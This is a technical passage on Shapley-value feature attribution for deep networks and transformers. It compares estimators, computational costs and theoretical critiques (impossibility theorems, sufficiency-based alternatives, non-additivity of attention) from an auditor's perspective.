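Occlusion, LIME and RISE differ from Shapley values in how they turn outputs into scores. According to *Explaining by Removing*, by Covert and colleagues, RISE gives a feature the average output over random masks that leave it visible. For the two redundant markers, the output is 1 whenever either is visible, so RISE scores each marker 1 and occlusion scores each 0. The scores should add up to 1, the difference to be explained, but RISE's total is 2 and occlusion's is 0. The Shapley values, 1/2 each, add up correctly. RISE and occlusion can still be useful for finding important regions, but their scores are not shares of the prediction.

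Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of Shapley's idea to quantities that can change gradually. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each feature's change from baseline to input into small steps and computing Shapley values with each step as a separate player. As the steps get smaller, almost every random ordering of them traces a path close to the straight line from baseline to input, which is the path Integrated Gradients follows.

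Consider the function f = x_1 × x_2², explained at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). If either feature is missing, the output is 0, so whichever feature is added second adds 1, and the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Integrated Gradients follows the points (α, α), where the gradient is α² for x_1 and 2α² for x_2. Averaging these from α = 0 to α = 1 gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3. If each feature moves in two half-steps, the average over all orders gives x_1 a score of 5/12, already halfway from its Shapley value of 1/2 to its Integrated Gradients score of 1/3.

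Both pairs of scores add up to 1, and both methods satisfy versions of the four axioms for continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that each method is the only one that satisfies a particular longer list of axioms. The list for Integrated Gradients includes proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is 0. For (x_1 + x_2)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values are 170 and 46. The list for Shapley values with a single baseline includes the condition that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must not lower its score. Since each method is unique under its own list, an auditor can't use uniqueness to choose between them.

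DeepSHAP applies Shapley's rule to one layer of a network at a time, so its scores depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product x_1 × x_2 × x_3, where all features are 1 and the baseline is 0. If the network multiplies x_1 by x_2 first and then by x_3, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x_3 and a quarter to each of the others. If the network multiplies x_2 by x_3 first, x_1 gets half. Both networks compute the same function, and Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each, so DeepSHAP loses the symmetry of Shapley's rule.

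TreeSHAP uses the splits of a tree model, and in its original form it also took the distribution of the missing features from the tree. Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed interventional ones but gave too much credit to the most predictive feature. They attribute this to the method favouring early splits, where the most predictive features usually appear. An auditor who used TreeSHAP on the tree and DeepSHAP on the networks would be comparing scores from different value functions, although both would be labelled SHAP.

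### Shapley values computed from attention weights

Some researchers have applied Shapley's rule to attention weights, hoping to give attention maps the same guarantees. The guarantees then apply to the attention weights, not the prediction.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky connected Shapley values to attention flow, a method that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between positions and finds the largest flow the pipes can carry. They proved that each token's flow is its Shapley value if the tokens belong to the same layer and the value function is the total flow through the tokens present. Their proof calculates the flow once, for the full network, so removing a token subtracts its share. Each token therefore adds the same amount in every order, and that amount is its Shapley value. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) proves a similar result and calls the correspondence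 trivial. It also points out that the earlier construction may violate symmetry, because a maximum flow can divide unequally between equivalent tokens.

Any list of scores consists of Shapley values in this sense, because one can define the value of a set as the sum of its members' scores. In the three-token layer, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the Shapley values of "total attention received". The first token still gets the highest score, even though its value in the layer is 0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values, but their proof assumes that a removed token's attention passes to the others. They also acknowledge that their result for attention flow holds only for total flow, which does not measure whether the prediction is correct.

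Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, built value functions from attention weights multiplied by the positive part of their gradients. The simplest function adds up these products for the attention from the summary position to each word. Because it is a sum, computing Shapley values leaves the ranking of the words unchanged, as they acknowledge. Other versions add up the attention between pairs of words, so a word's contribution depends on which other words are present. None of these functions runs the model on a shortened text, so the approach depends on attention carrying most of the information that matters for the output.

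The team tested the scores on text classifiers built on BERT by masking the highest-ranked words and measuring how far the predicted output fell. The table shows the average fall, where larger is better.

| Source of the ranking | Film-review sentences | IMDb film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the summary position | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
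| The same attention times positive gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP on the input words | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The version with gradients did about as well as SHAP on the sentences, better on the longer reviews and worse on news. When the team instead kept only the top fifth of the words, SHAP preserved the original classification best on all three datasets. The Shapley step does not change the ranking in either attention row, so the improvement between the two rows comes entirely from the gradients, which contain information about the class that attention weights lack.

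Such scores take only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SHAP must run the model many times. But they require the same model access and architecture as ordinary attention maps.

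## Computing Shapley values for deep networks

The Shapley formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 20 have about a million. A standard vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches, which have about 10^59 subsets, too many to compute Shapley values by running the model on every subset. Each subset can also take more than one query (run of the model). Interventional removal with 100 background images, for example, takes 100 queries per subset.

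Most software estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets of input features. The main alternatives query the network less often, either by using its internal structure or by training a second network to predict the values.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits its linear model by finding a constant β_0 and one score β_i per feature that minimise

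Σ_S π(S) × [v(S) − β_0 − Σ_{i in S} β_i]²

The weight π(S) is larger for subsets that leave the input closer to the original. LIME usually also limits how many features can have a nonzero score.

In the earlier X-ray example, the probability of pneumonia was 0.10 with nothing present, 0.30 with only the rest of the image, 0.50 with only the corner and 0.80 with both. Suppose LIME gives the full image a weight of 1, each image with one feature 0.5 and the empty image 0.2. The best fit then scores the corner 0.47 and the rest 0.27. These scores add up to 0.74, but the probability rises by only 0.70 from the empty image to the full one. Equal weights would give the Shapley values, 0.45 and 0.25, but they generally don't when there are three or more features.

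KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, replaces LIME's adjustable weights with the one set that leads to Shapley values:

w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula is infinite for the empty and full sets, so KernelSHAP makes the fit match those two outputs exactly. The algorithm has four steps:

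1. Query the model with all the features and with none. The difference is the total that the scores must add up to.
2. Draw subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to w(S).
3. For each subset, remove the features outside it and record the output.
4. Find the d scores whose sums best predict the recorded outputs, given the total from step 1.

In the X-ray example, the corner alone raises the output by 0.40 and the rest alone raises it by 0.20. The sum is 0.60, which is 0.10 short of the required 0.70. The two subsets have equal weight, so the fit divides the missing 0.10 equally and gives 0.45 for the corner and 0.25 for the rest. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that a fit to all the subsets always gives the exact Shapley values (recounted in Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, 2026). A fit to a sample of the subsets gives an estimate.

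Step 4 makes the scores add up correctly even when the sample is far too small, so the auditor cannot detect a poor estimate by checking the total, although this check does work for Integrated Gradients. To see how reliable the scores are, the auditor has to repeat the estimate with new subsets and check how much the scores change.

### Random orders and paired subsets

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value more directly. It draws a random order, adds the features one at a time, credits each with the change it makes in the output, and averages the credits over many orders. Each of the two redundant hospital markers gets a credit of 1 in about half of the orders and 0 in the others. After 100 orders, the average typically differs from the true value of 0.5 by about 0.05, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

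With 196 patches, 100 orders take about 19,500 queries. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP* that such direct methods use each output for at most two features, the one just added and the one added next. KernelSHAP uses each output to estimate all the scores.

Both methods improve with paired sampling, which queries every sampled subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. The X-ray example shows why. The corner's Shapley value of 0.45 can be written as

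½ × [v(both) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(corner) − v(rest)] = ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.20

Each bracket compares a subset with its complement. If the model's outputs for a subset and its complement both rose by the same amount, no score would change. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues show that this holds for any number of features. Shapley values depend only on the "odd" part of the value function, which is half the difference between each subset's output and its complement's. The remaining "even" part adds noise when subsets are sampled without their complements, and pairing them removes it. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that KernelSHAP with pairing gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that also models the interaction between every two features.

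### Newer estimators

Leverage SHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that draws subsets of every size equally often. With 196 patches, standard KernelSHAP is about 49 times as likely to draw a subset of one patch as a subset of 98. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) proves that Leverage SHAP's fit will be nearly as good as the best possible linear fit, and that the number of subsets it needs for this grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This guarantee is less useful when features interact strongly, because even the best linear fit is then poor.

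Three other estimators fit something richer than a linear function:

- Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, or RegressionMSR, trains boosted trees to predict the output for each subset and computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the trees' errors and adds them as a correction.
- PolySHAP adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression and divides each term's coefficient equally among its features, as in the proof that the axioms allow only one set of scores. The regression needs more subsets than it has terms, and 196 patches form 19,110 pairs and about 1.2 million triples.
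- OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, fits only the odd part. It first uses boosted trees to find the interactions that matter and then runs a regression on those alone.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared these estimators using about 100 evaluations of the value function per feature. The table shows each estimator's mean squared error on four of their eight tasks, divided by Leverage SHAP's error.

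| Estimator | Language model, 14 features | Image transformer, 16 patches | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | No result |
| RegressionMSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight tasks, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the language model and the image transformer. PolySHAP's advantage depends heavily on the task. On a real-estate dataset with 15 features, its error was about a thousandth of Leverage SHAP's.

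*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses subsets as it goes, each time picking the pair that would most reduce the uncertainty about the scores. Averaged over 14 tasks, it had the lowest error at every evaluation budget and needed as few as half the evaluations that OddSHAP did for the same accuracy. However, choosing the subsets took up to about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations on the larger tasks. OddSHAP was faster overall when an evaluation took 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time when an evaluation took 0.1 seconds or more.

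All these estimators need only queries to the model, but their accuracy on large networks is hard to check because measuring the error requires the exact Shapley values. The image tasks in these benchmarks have at most 16 features, few enough to query the model on every subset, and the tasks with many features are tabular.

### Exact values for small networks

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute exact values for some larger problems without querying every subset. Their method groups the subsets and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest output the network could give for any subset in a group. From these it derives lower and upper bounds on each Shapley value, which it then tightens by splitting groups.

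The two redundant markers show how splitting helps. Adding marker 1 changes the output by between 0 and 1, so its Shapley value lies in that range. The method then splits the subsets by whether marker 2 is present. The change is exactly 1 when marker 2 is absent and 0 when it is present. The two groups have equal weight, so the Shapley value is exactly 0.5.

On small networks for tabular data, Verified SHAP found exact values for up to 25 features, which have about 34 million subsets and took 316 seconds. Software that queries every subset ran out of memory above 20 features. With 60 features, Verified SHAP took 13 seconds to bound each value to within 10% of the network's output. But it could not find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features did not reliably predict difficulty. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, it found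 exact values for 64 image regions in 34 seconds, because many of the subsets gave the same output.

Exact values also allow a fairer test of the estimators. On three tabular networks, Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while the tree version of RegressionMSR did well on some datasets and badly on others.

Verified SHAP requires the network's weights, and its speed depends on the type of network. On one dataset, it took 25 seconds for a network with ReLUs and 670 seconds for one with tanh, a smooth activation function. All of these networks are far smaller than a working vision transformer.

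### Training a network to predict the scores

Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 evaluations per image to converge on a vision transformer with 196 patches. Even with paired sampling, it took about 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations, or 30 minutes to two hours. Their alternative, ViT Shapley, does most of the computation in advance, in three stages.

The first stage makes it possible to remove patches, by masking them before the softmax in every attention layer.

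The second stage trains a surrogate, the fine-tuned copy of the classifier described earlier, to predict the original classifier's full-image output from the visible patches. The best prediction is the original classifier's average output over all images that match those patches, so ViT Shapley approximates conditional removal.

The third stage trains another transformer, the explainer, to output a score for every patch and class. Its training loss is KernelSHAP's weighted error, averaged over many images and subsets, so training doesn't require exact Shapley values. Training took about 19 hours for a set of photographs and 60 hours for a set of bone X-rays. The trained explainer then explains an image in one pass, which takes about 10 milliseconds.

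On 100 photographs, the explainer's scores had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with fully converged KernelSHAP for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to reach the same accuracy, or 40,000 with paired sampling. Covert and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the explainer's average error, but it depends on the unknown loss that exact Shapley values would achieve. As with KernelSHAP, the scores always add up to the right total, so checking the total does not reveal errors in individual scores.

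Reducing the computation this way gives up much of what made Shapley values attractive for audits. ViT Shapley needs attention layers it can mask, the classifier's weights and a large set of suitable images. An auditor comparing a transformer with a boosted tree would need a different method for the tree. The explainer also never runs the audited classifier on the image it explains. If the vendor updates the classifier, or the images come from a hospital unlike those in the training set, the explainer will still produce scores, and nothing in them will show that they are no longer reliable.

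### What the queries cost

Suppose KernelSHAP needs 100,000 queries per image, each query takes one millisecond, and the removal rule needs only one query per subset. One image then takes 100 seconds, and 1,000 images take about 28 hours. A gradient takes one backward pass per image. Covert and colleagues measured 23 milliseconds for a gradient on the bone X-rays, so 1,000 images would take 23 seconds.

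These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Covert and colleagues report convergence times that work out to about six milliseconds per query, which would increase the 28 hours to a week. At that speed, KernelSHAP could explain only about 114 images in the 19 hours spent training the explainer. If the removal rule averages over 100 background images, the original 28 hours would increase to about 116 days.

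Using fewer features is often the fastest solution. If the auditor divides the X-ray into a four-by-four grid of blocks, there are only 65,536 subsets. Querying all of them takes 66 seconds at one millisecond each, so exact values for 16 blocks take less time to compute than rough estimates for 196 patches. The blocks are too coarse to separate a small metal token from its surroundings, but an auditor who already suspects the token can make it a separate feature and divide the rest of the image coarsely.

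### Language models

A long prompt to a language model can contain thousands of tokens, and each query may take a second or more. Auditors therefore group tokens into larger features, such as words, sentences or whole documents. Some methods score paragraphs first, then divide the important ones into sentences and words. The auditor also has to turn the model's answer into a number. A common choice is the probability the model assigns to its original answer when part of the prompt is missing.

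Scoring each word separately can be misleading when words work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Separate scores credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, but the effect comes from their combination. SPEX looks for such combinations among up to about 1,000 features. It writes the value function as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, and assumes that only a few terms are large. It then uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so that the pattern of outputs reveals which groups have large terms.

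Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, which they could only query. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and the model still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the strongest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". With SPEX, they found that these occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but doesn't prove it.

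SPEX can fail when many interactions matter, and it needs many model queries. According to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), SPEX takes about 20,000 queries for 100 features, or about five and a half hours at one second each. The ProxySPEX method needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when a group of features has a large term, the groups formed by removing one of those features usually do too. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them on the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. On inputs with dozens to hundreds of features, it predicted the outputs for new random masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear model without interactions.

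Butler and colleagues note that SHAP scores do very badly on this test, sometimes worse than always guessing the average output. This is partly because the test suits other methods better. Random masks nearly always hide about half the features, while Shapley values give every subset size equal weight. A poor result therefore shows that adding up Shapley values is a bad way to predict the output for such masks, not that the values are wrong.

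Language models pose a further problem because they usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which of Shapley's axioms still hold in this case and finds that completeness does not. In the X-ray example, both features' scores depend on the output for the corner alone. If that output were 0.50 in one calculation and 0.56 in the other, the corner would get 0.45 and the rest 0.22, for a total of 0.67 instead of 0.70.

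Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the first output for each subset and reusing it, but the scores still depend on chance. If the stored output is 0.50, the corner gets 0.45, and if it is 0.56, the corner gets 0.48. The total is 0.70 in both cases. They also tested a version that reduces computation by removing words only within a short window that slides along the prompt. This version loses completeness even with stored outputs, and it loses symmetry because two equally important words can have different neighbours in their windows.

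They count the null player axiom as satisfied in every version, but only in the sense that a word scores 0 if the recorded outputs are identical with and without it. When answers vary at random, the recorded outputs will usually differ even for a word that has no effect, so it will get a nonzero score. An auditor can average many answers for each subset, which multiplies the number of queries, or avoid sampling by using the probability of a fixed answer, if the service provides it.

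## What a Shapley value does not tell an auditor

Even an exact Shapley value may not tell an auditor whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. Suppose two models each have one feature x, with a baseline of 0 and a patient with x = 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is f(x) = 3x − 2x², which peaks at x = 0.75 and then falls. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient, so by completeness x gets a score of 1 in both. If the patient's reading rises to 1.1, model A's output rises to 1.1 and model B's drops to 0.88. An auditor who took the positive score to mean that a higher reading raises the output would be wrong about model B.

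The calculation is correct, since both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. Defenders of Shapley values respond to most criticisms by arguing that a score is the answer to a stated question about a stated value function, and that errors come from reading it as the answer to a different question. That argument works for the one-feature example, but less well when few people would ever ask the stated question.

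### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. The auditor must use the scores alone to choose between two hypotheses about the model near a given input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that raising it lowers the output. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the worst case among the models that fit the true hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1 for this kind of guessing, so a useful test must have a sum above 1.

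Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test can exceed 1 if it uses a method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with interventional removal are both complete and linear. The researchers expect a similar result for SHAP with conditional removal, but it would need a different proof.

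The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the range the auditor is asking about, as a black image or one distant training example would. The model class must also include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and their scores do reveal their behaviour.

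The proof constructs a model that has any score we choose and either rises or falls near the patient. Suppose the auditor asks about x between 0.9 and 1.1. For a model that falls there, we can use f(x) = 2 − x, which gives 1 for the patient, at x = 1, and 1.1 at x = 0.9. We can then draw a straight line from the point at x = 0.9 to any value at the baseline. The feature's score is the patient's output minus the baseline output, so it is 1 if the line ends at 0, 0 if it ends at 1, and 5 if it ends at −4. We can do the same with a model that rises near the patient, so every score is compatible with both a rising and a falling model. For several features, we build one such function for each and add them up.

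A Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a model's output is insensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues read Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The criteria may well have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone aren't enough to show this.

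The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and uses no baseline. In the opening example, the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which correctly predicts the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect sensitivity to a feature if the change is small enough. Even for small changes, complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing, because the model's behaviour at the distant baseline still affects their scores. How small the change must be for the gradient to work depends on the model. For example, a ReLU network's gradient can jump just beyond the patient's reading.

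A worst-case analysis does not show how often Shapley values mislead on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Take n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. At x = 1, the Shapley value is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. For about 31% of the models, a lies between 0.5 and 2.78, so the Shapley value is negative although the output is rising. Under the general conditions of their result, the sign is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models.

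They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and used 20 test cases for each network. On the seven classification tasks, the networks' average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. To establish the right answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They tested whether one could use the scores to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

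SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on only some of the tabular datasets, and no method did so on the images. The results were similar when the features moved by anywhere from 1% to 50% of their range. These tests concern changes around the present input, which suits local methods. The image tests also treated single pixels as features, whereas an auditor would score the whole hospital token and then cover it.

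Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the auditor wants to know whether moving one pixel by up to 0.05 can shift the output by 0.01. By their formula, each randomly chosen value has a 40% chance of exposing such an effect, so five queries have a 92% chance of finding it and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For the ten pixels of a watermark, reaching a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. An auditor who already knows which change matters, such as painting over the token, needs only one query beyond the original prediction.

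With one feature, the Shapley value is exactly the output minus the baseline output, so it correctly answers an auditor who asks about that difference. The theorem doesn't apply to that question, because the baseline then lies inside the range. With many features, however, a Shapley value averages a feature's effects over a huge number of partial inputs, and it is hard to think of an audit question about that average. Sarpong and Commey note that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a report should state them alongside the scores.

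### Features that settle a decision and score zero

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors object that a feature that settles a decision can have a Shapley value of zero, while a feature that cannot affect the decision can have a nonzero value. They define importance logically, using sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their present values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed.

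Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a family of small models with two yes-or-no features. One of them sorts cases into classes numbered −2, 1 and 2:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has 1 for both features and an output of 1. Feature 1 settles it, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Feature 2 makes no difference as long as feature 1 keeps its value. To compute SHAP scores, we average the output over all the rows that match the features we fix:

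| Features fixed | Average output | Output guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | No |
| Feature 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

Fixing feature 1 first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it second lowers the average by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing feature 2 first raises the average by 1, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. These scores come from the outputs −2 and 2, which occur only when feature 1 is 0 but still enter the averages. One can produce almost any scores by changing these two outputs, without changing the decision itself.

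The group's verdict has softened over time. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that such cases exist, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole approach "fundamentally flawed". *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that they exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, but left open how common they are. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) responded to the criticism that the examples were artificial by constructing models with smoothly varying outputs that have the same problem. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) then attributed the problem entirely to the value function, not to Shapley's rule.

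To fix this, they use a value function that is 1 for a sufficient set of features and 0 for any other set. In the table, this replaces the average output with the answer in the last column. Feature 1 then raises the value from 0 to 1 whether it is added first or second, so it scores 1, and feature 2 scores 0. Political scientists measure voting power in much the same way, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

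Checking sufficiency exactly means considering every possible input, which is impractical for large models. The group's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs and their recorded outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals. It therefore counts a set of features as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. It scores the agreement between their top five features from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average score was 0.84 on a flower dataset with only four features, 0.37 on census data and close to 0 on the digits.

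The two scores measure different things and should be expected to disagree, though Létoffé and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence against SHAP. The usual score measures how far each feature moves the output from its average, and the zero for feature 1 means that its effects cancel. The new score measures how often a feature completes a guarantee. It also has drawbacks. A token that raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.50 to 0.80 gets no credit if the other features could still reverse the label, and for numerical outputs someone has to decide how large a change counts.

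The example matters to auditors because it shows that a Shapley value of zero doesn't prove a model ignores a forbidden feature. If feature 1 were a patient's sex, switching it would change the output from 1 to 2, which a single query would reveal. Some users defend SHAP by pointing to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

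### The axioms and the questions people ask

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that dividing a payoff among players is a poor model of what people want from explanations. A patient may want to know what would have changed the result, and a hospital may want to know whether a classifier will work with its own scanner. The Shapley axioms address neither question. They guarantee that the division is fair once someone has decided who the players are, and the paper shows that this decision can change the resulting values.

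The earlier X-ray example, with the corner and the rest of the image as its two features, illustrates their argument. Suppose its outputs came from conditional removal, and the auditor now adds a third feature, a hospital code that software reads off the token in the corner. The code carries the same information as the corner, so adding either one after the other changes nothing. The scores become:

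| Feature | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Hospital code | – | 0.22 |
| Rest of the image | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The predictions are the same, but the corner's score has halved and it no longer ranks first. Even the combined score of the corner and the code, 0.43, differs from the original 0.45. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree in this way if one included a perfect stand-in for a protected feature and the other didn't.

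Interventional removal gives the code a Shapley value of 0 if the model never reads it, but it produces unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which one feature is the product of two others, so replacing it alone creates a combination that cannot occur in the data. They also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who exploited such inputs to make a discriminatory model appear fair in KernelSHAP's explanations. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two removal rules a catch-22.

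Both columns in the table are correct for their own lists of features, so a defender of Shapley values can say the auditor asked two different questions. One solution is to score the corner and the code as a single feature. Another, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The code then always follows the corner and scores 0, while the corner again has the highest score, 0.43. Either way, the auditor has to know how the features are related, and Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

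Rankings also become unreliable across models when features nearly duplicate each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in this case no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Why one score per word does not fit a transformer

Removing a word with an attribution of 0.3 will not necessarily lower the output by 0.3, though people often read attributions this way. It would in an additive model, where every word has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of the weights plus a constant. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers cannot be additive, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output or one that depends only on the first word.

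The proof uses texts that repeat a single word. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 in an additive model with a constant of 0, the output is 1.5 for "perfect" and 3 for "perfect perfect". In a transformer, all copies of the word have the same value vector, and the attention weights sum to one, so their weighted average is that same vector however many copies there are. The same holds in the next layer, because its inputs are also identical, so the output never changes with the length of the text.

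The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which transformers use in practice to represent each word's position. With these, a network could in principle detect the length and correct for it. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to do this for all possible texts, and their experiments support that claim. They trained unmodified transformers on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. When they fed the models ever longer repetitions of "perfect", the outputs stayed almost constant, whereas a simple fully connected network learned the rule well.

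Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP scores for the repeated word. For the simple network, the scores stayed near the true weight of 1.5. For the transformers, they were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Leemann and colleagues count this as a failure to recover the rule behind the data. But if a model's output stays the same as the text grows, symmetry and completeness require each copy of the word to receive a smaller share. The scores describe the transformer correctly, including its failure to learn the rule. That failure should worry a scientist who hopes to learn about the data through the model, but an auditor wants to know about the model itself.

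A Shapley value still does not forecast how the output will change when a single token is removed. In the three-token attention layer, the first token's Shapley value, computed by masking, was −0.63. This suggests that removing the token would raise the output from 0.5 to 1.13, but the output rises to 1.67. The second token's value suggests that removing it would lower the output from 0.5 to −1.26, but the output falls only to −0.125.

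As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each word two scores. The value v is the output the word would produce on its own, and the importance s determines how much weight it takes from other words:

output = Σ α_i v_i, where α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The three-token layer has exactly this form, so SLALOM would correctly predict the effect of both removals. In one film review, the word "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so almost any other word overrides it. For a real model, the software runs the model on many shortened or random texts and fits the two scores to the outputs.

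When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation. But SHAP ranked the words just as well. In a test on film reviews that adds the highest-ranked words first, SHAP and SLALOM both averaged 0.032, compared with 0.094 for LIME (lower is better). With 5,000 queries each, SHAP took 11.6 seconds per text, and the two versions of SLALOM took 2.0 and 3.8 seconds.

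SLALOM only needs to query the model, but its formula assumes that the model combines words roughly as attention does. Leemann and colleagues advise against using it for models that are close to linear, and it was less reliable on a Mamba model. Shapley values have the same meaning for a transformer and a boosted tree, as long as nobody uses them to predict the effect of removing a single feature. An auditor who wants that consistency would lose it by switching to SLALOM.

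### The least core

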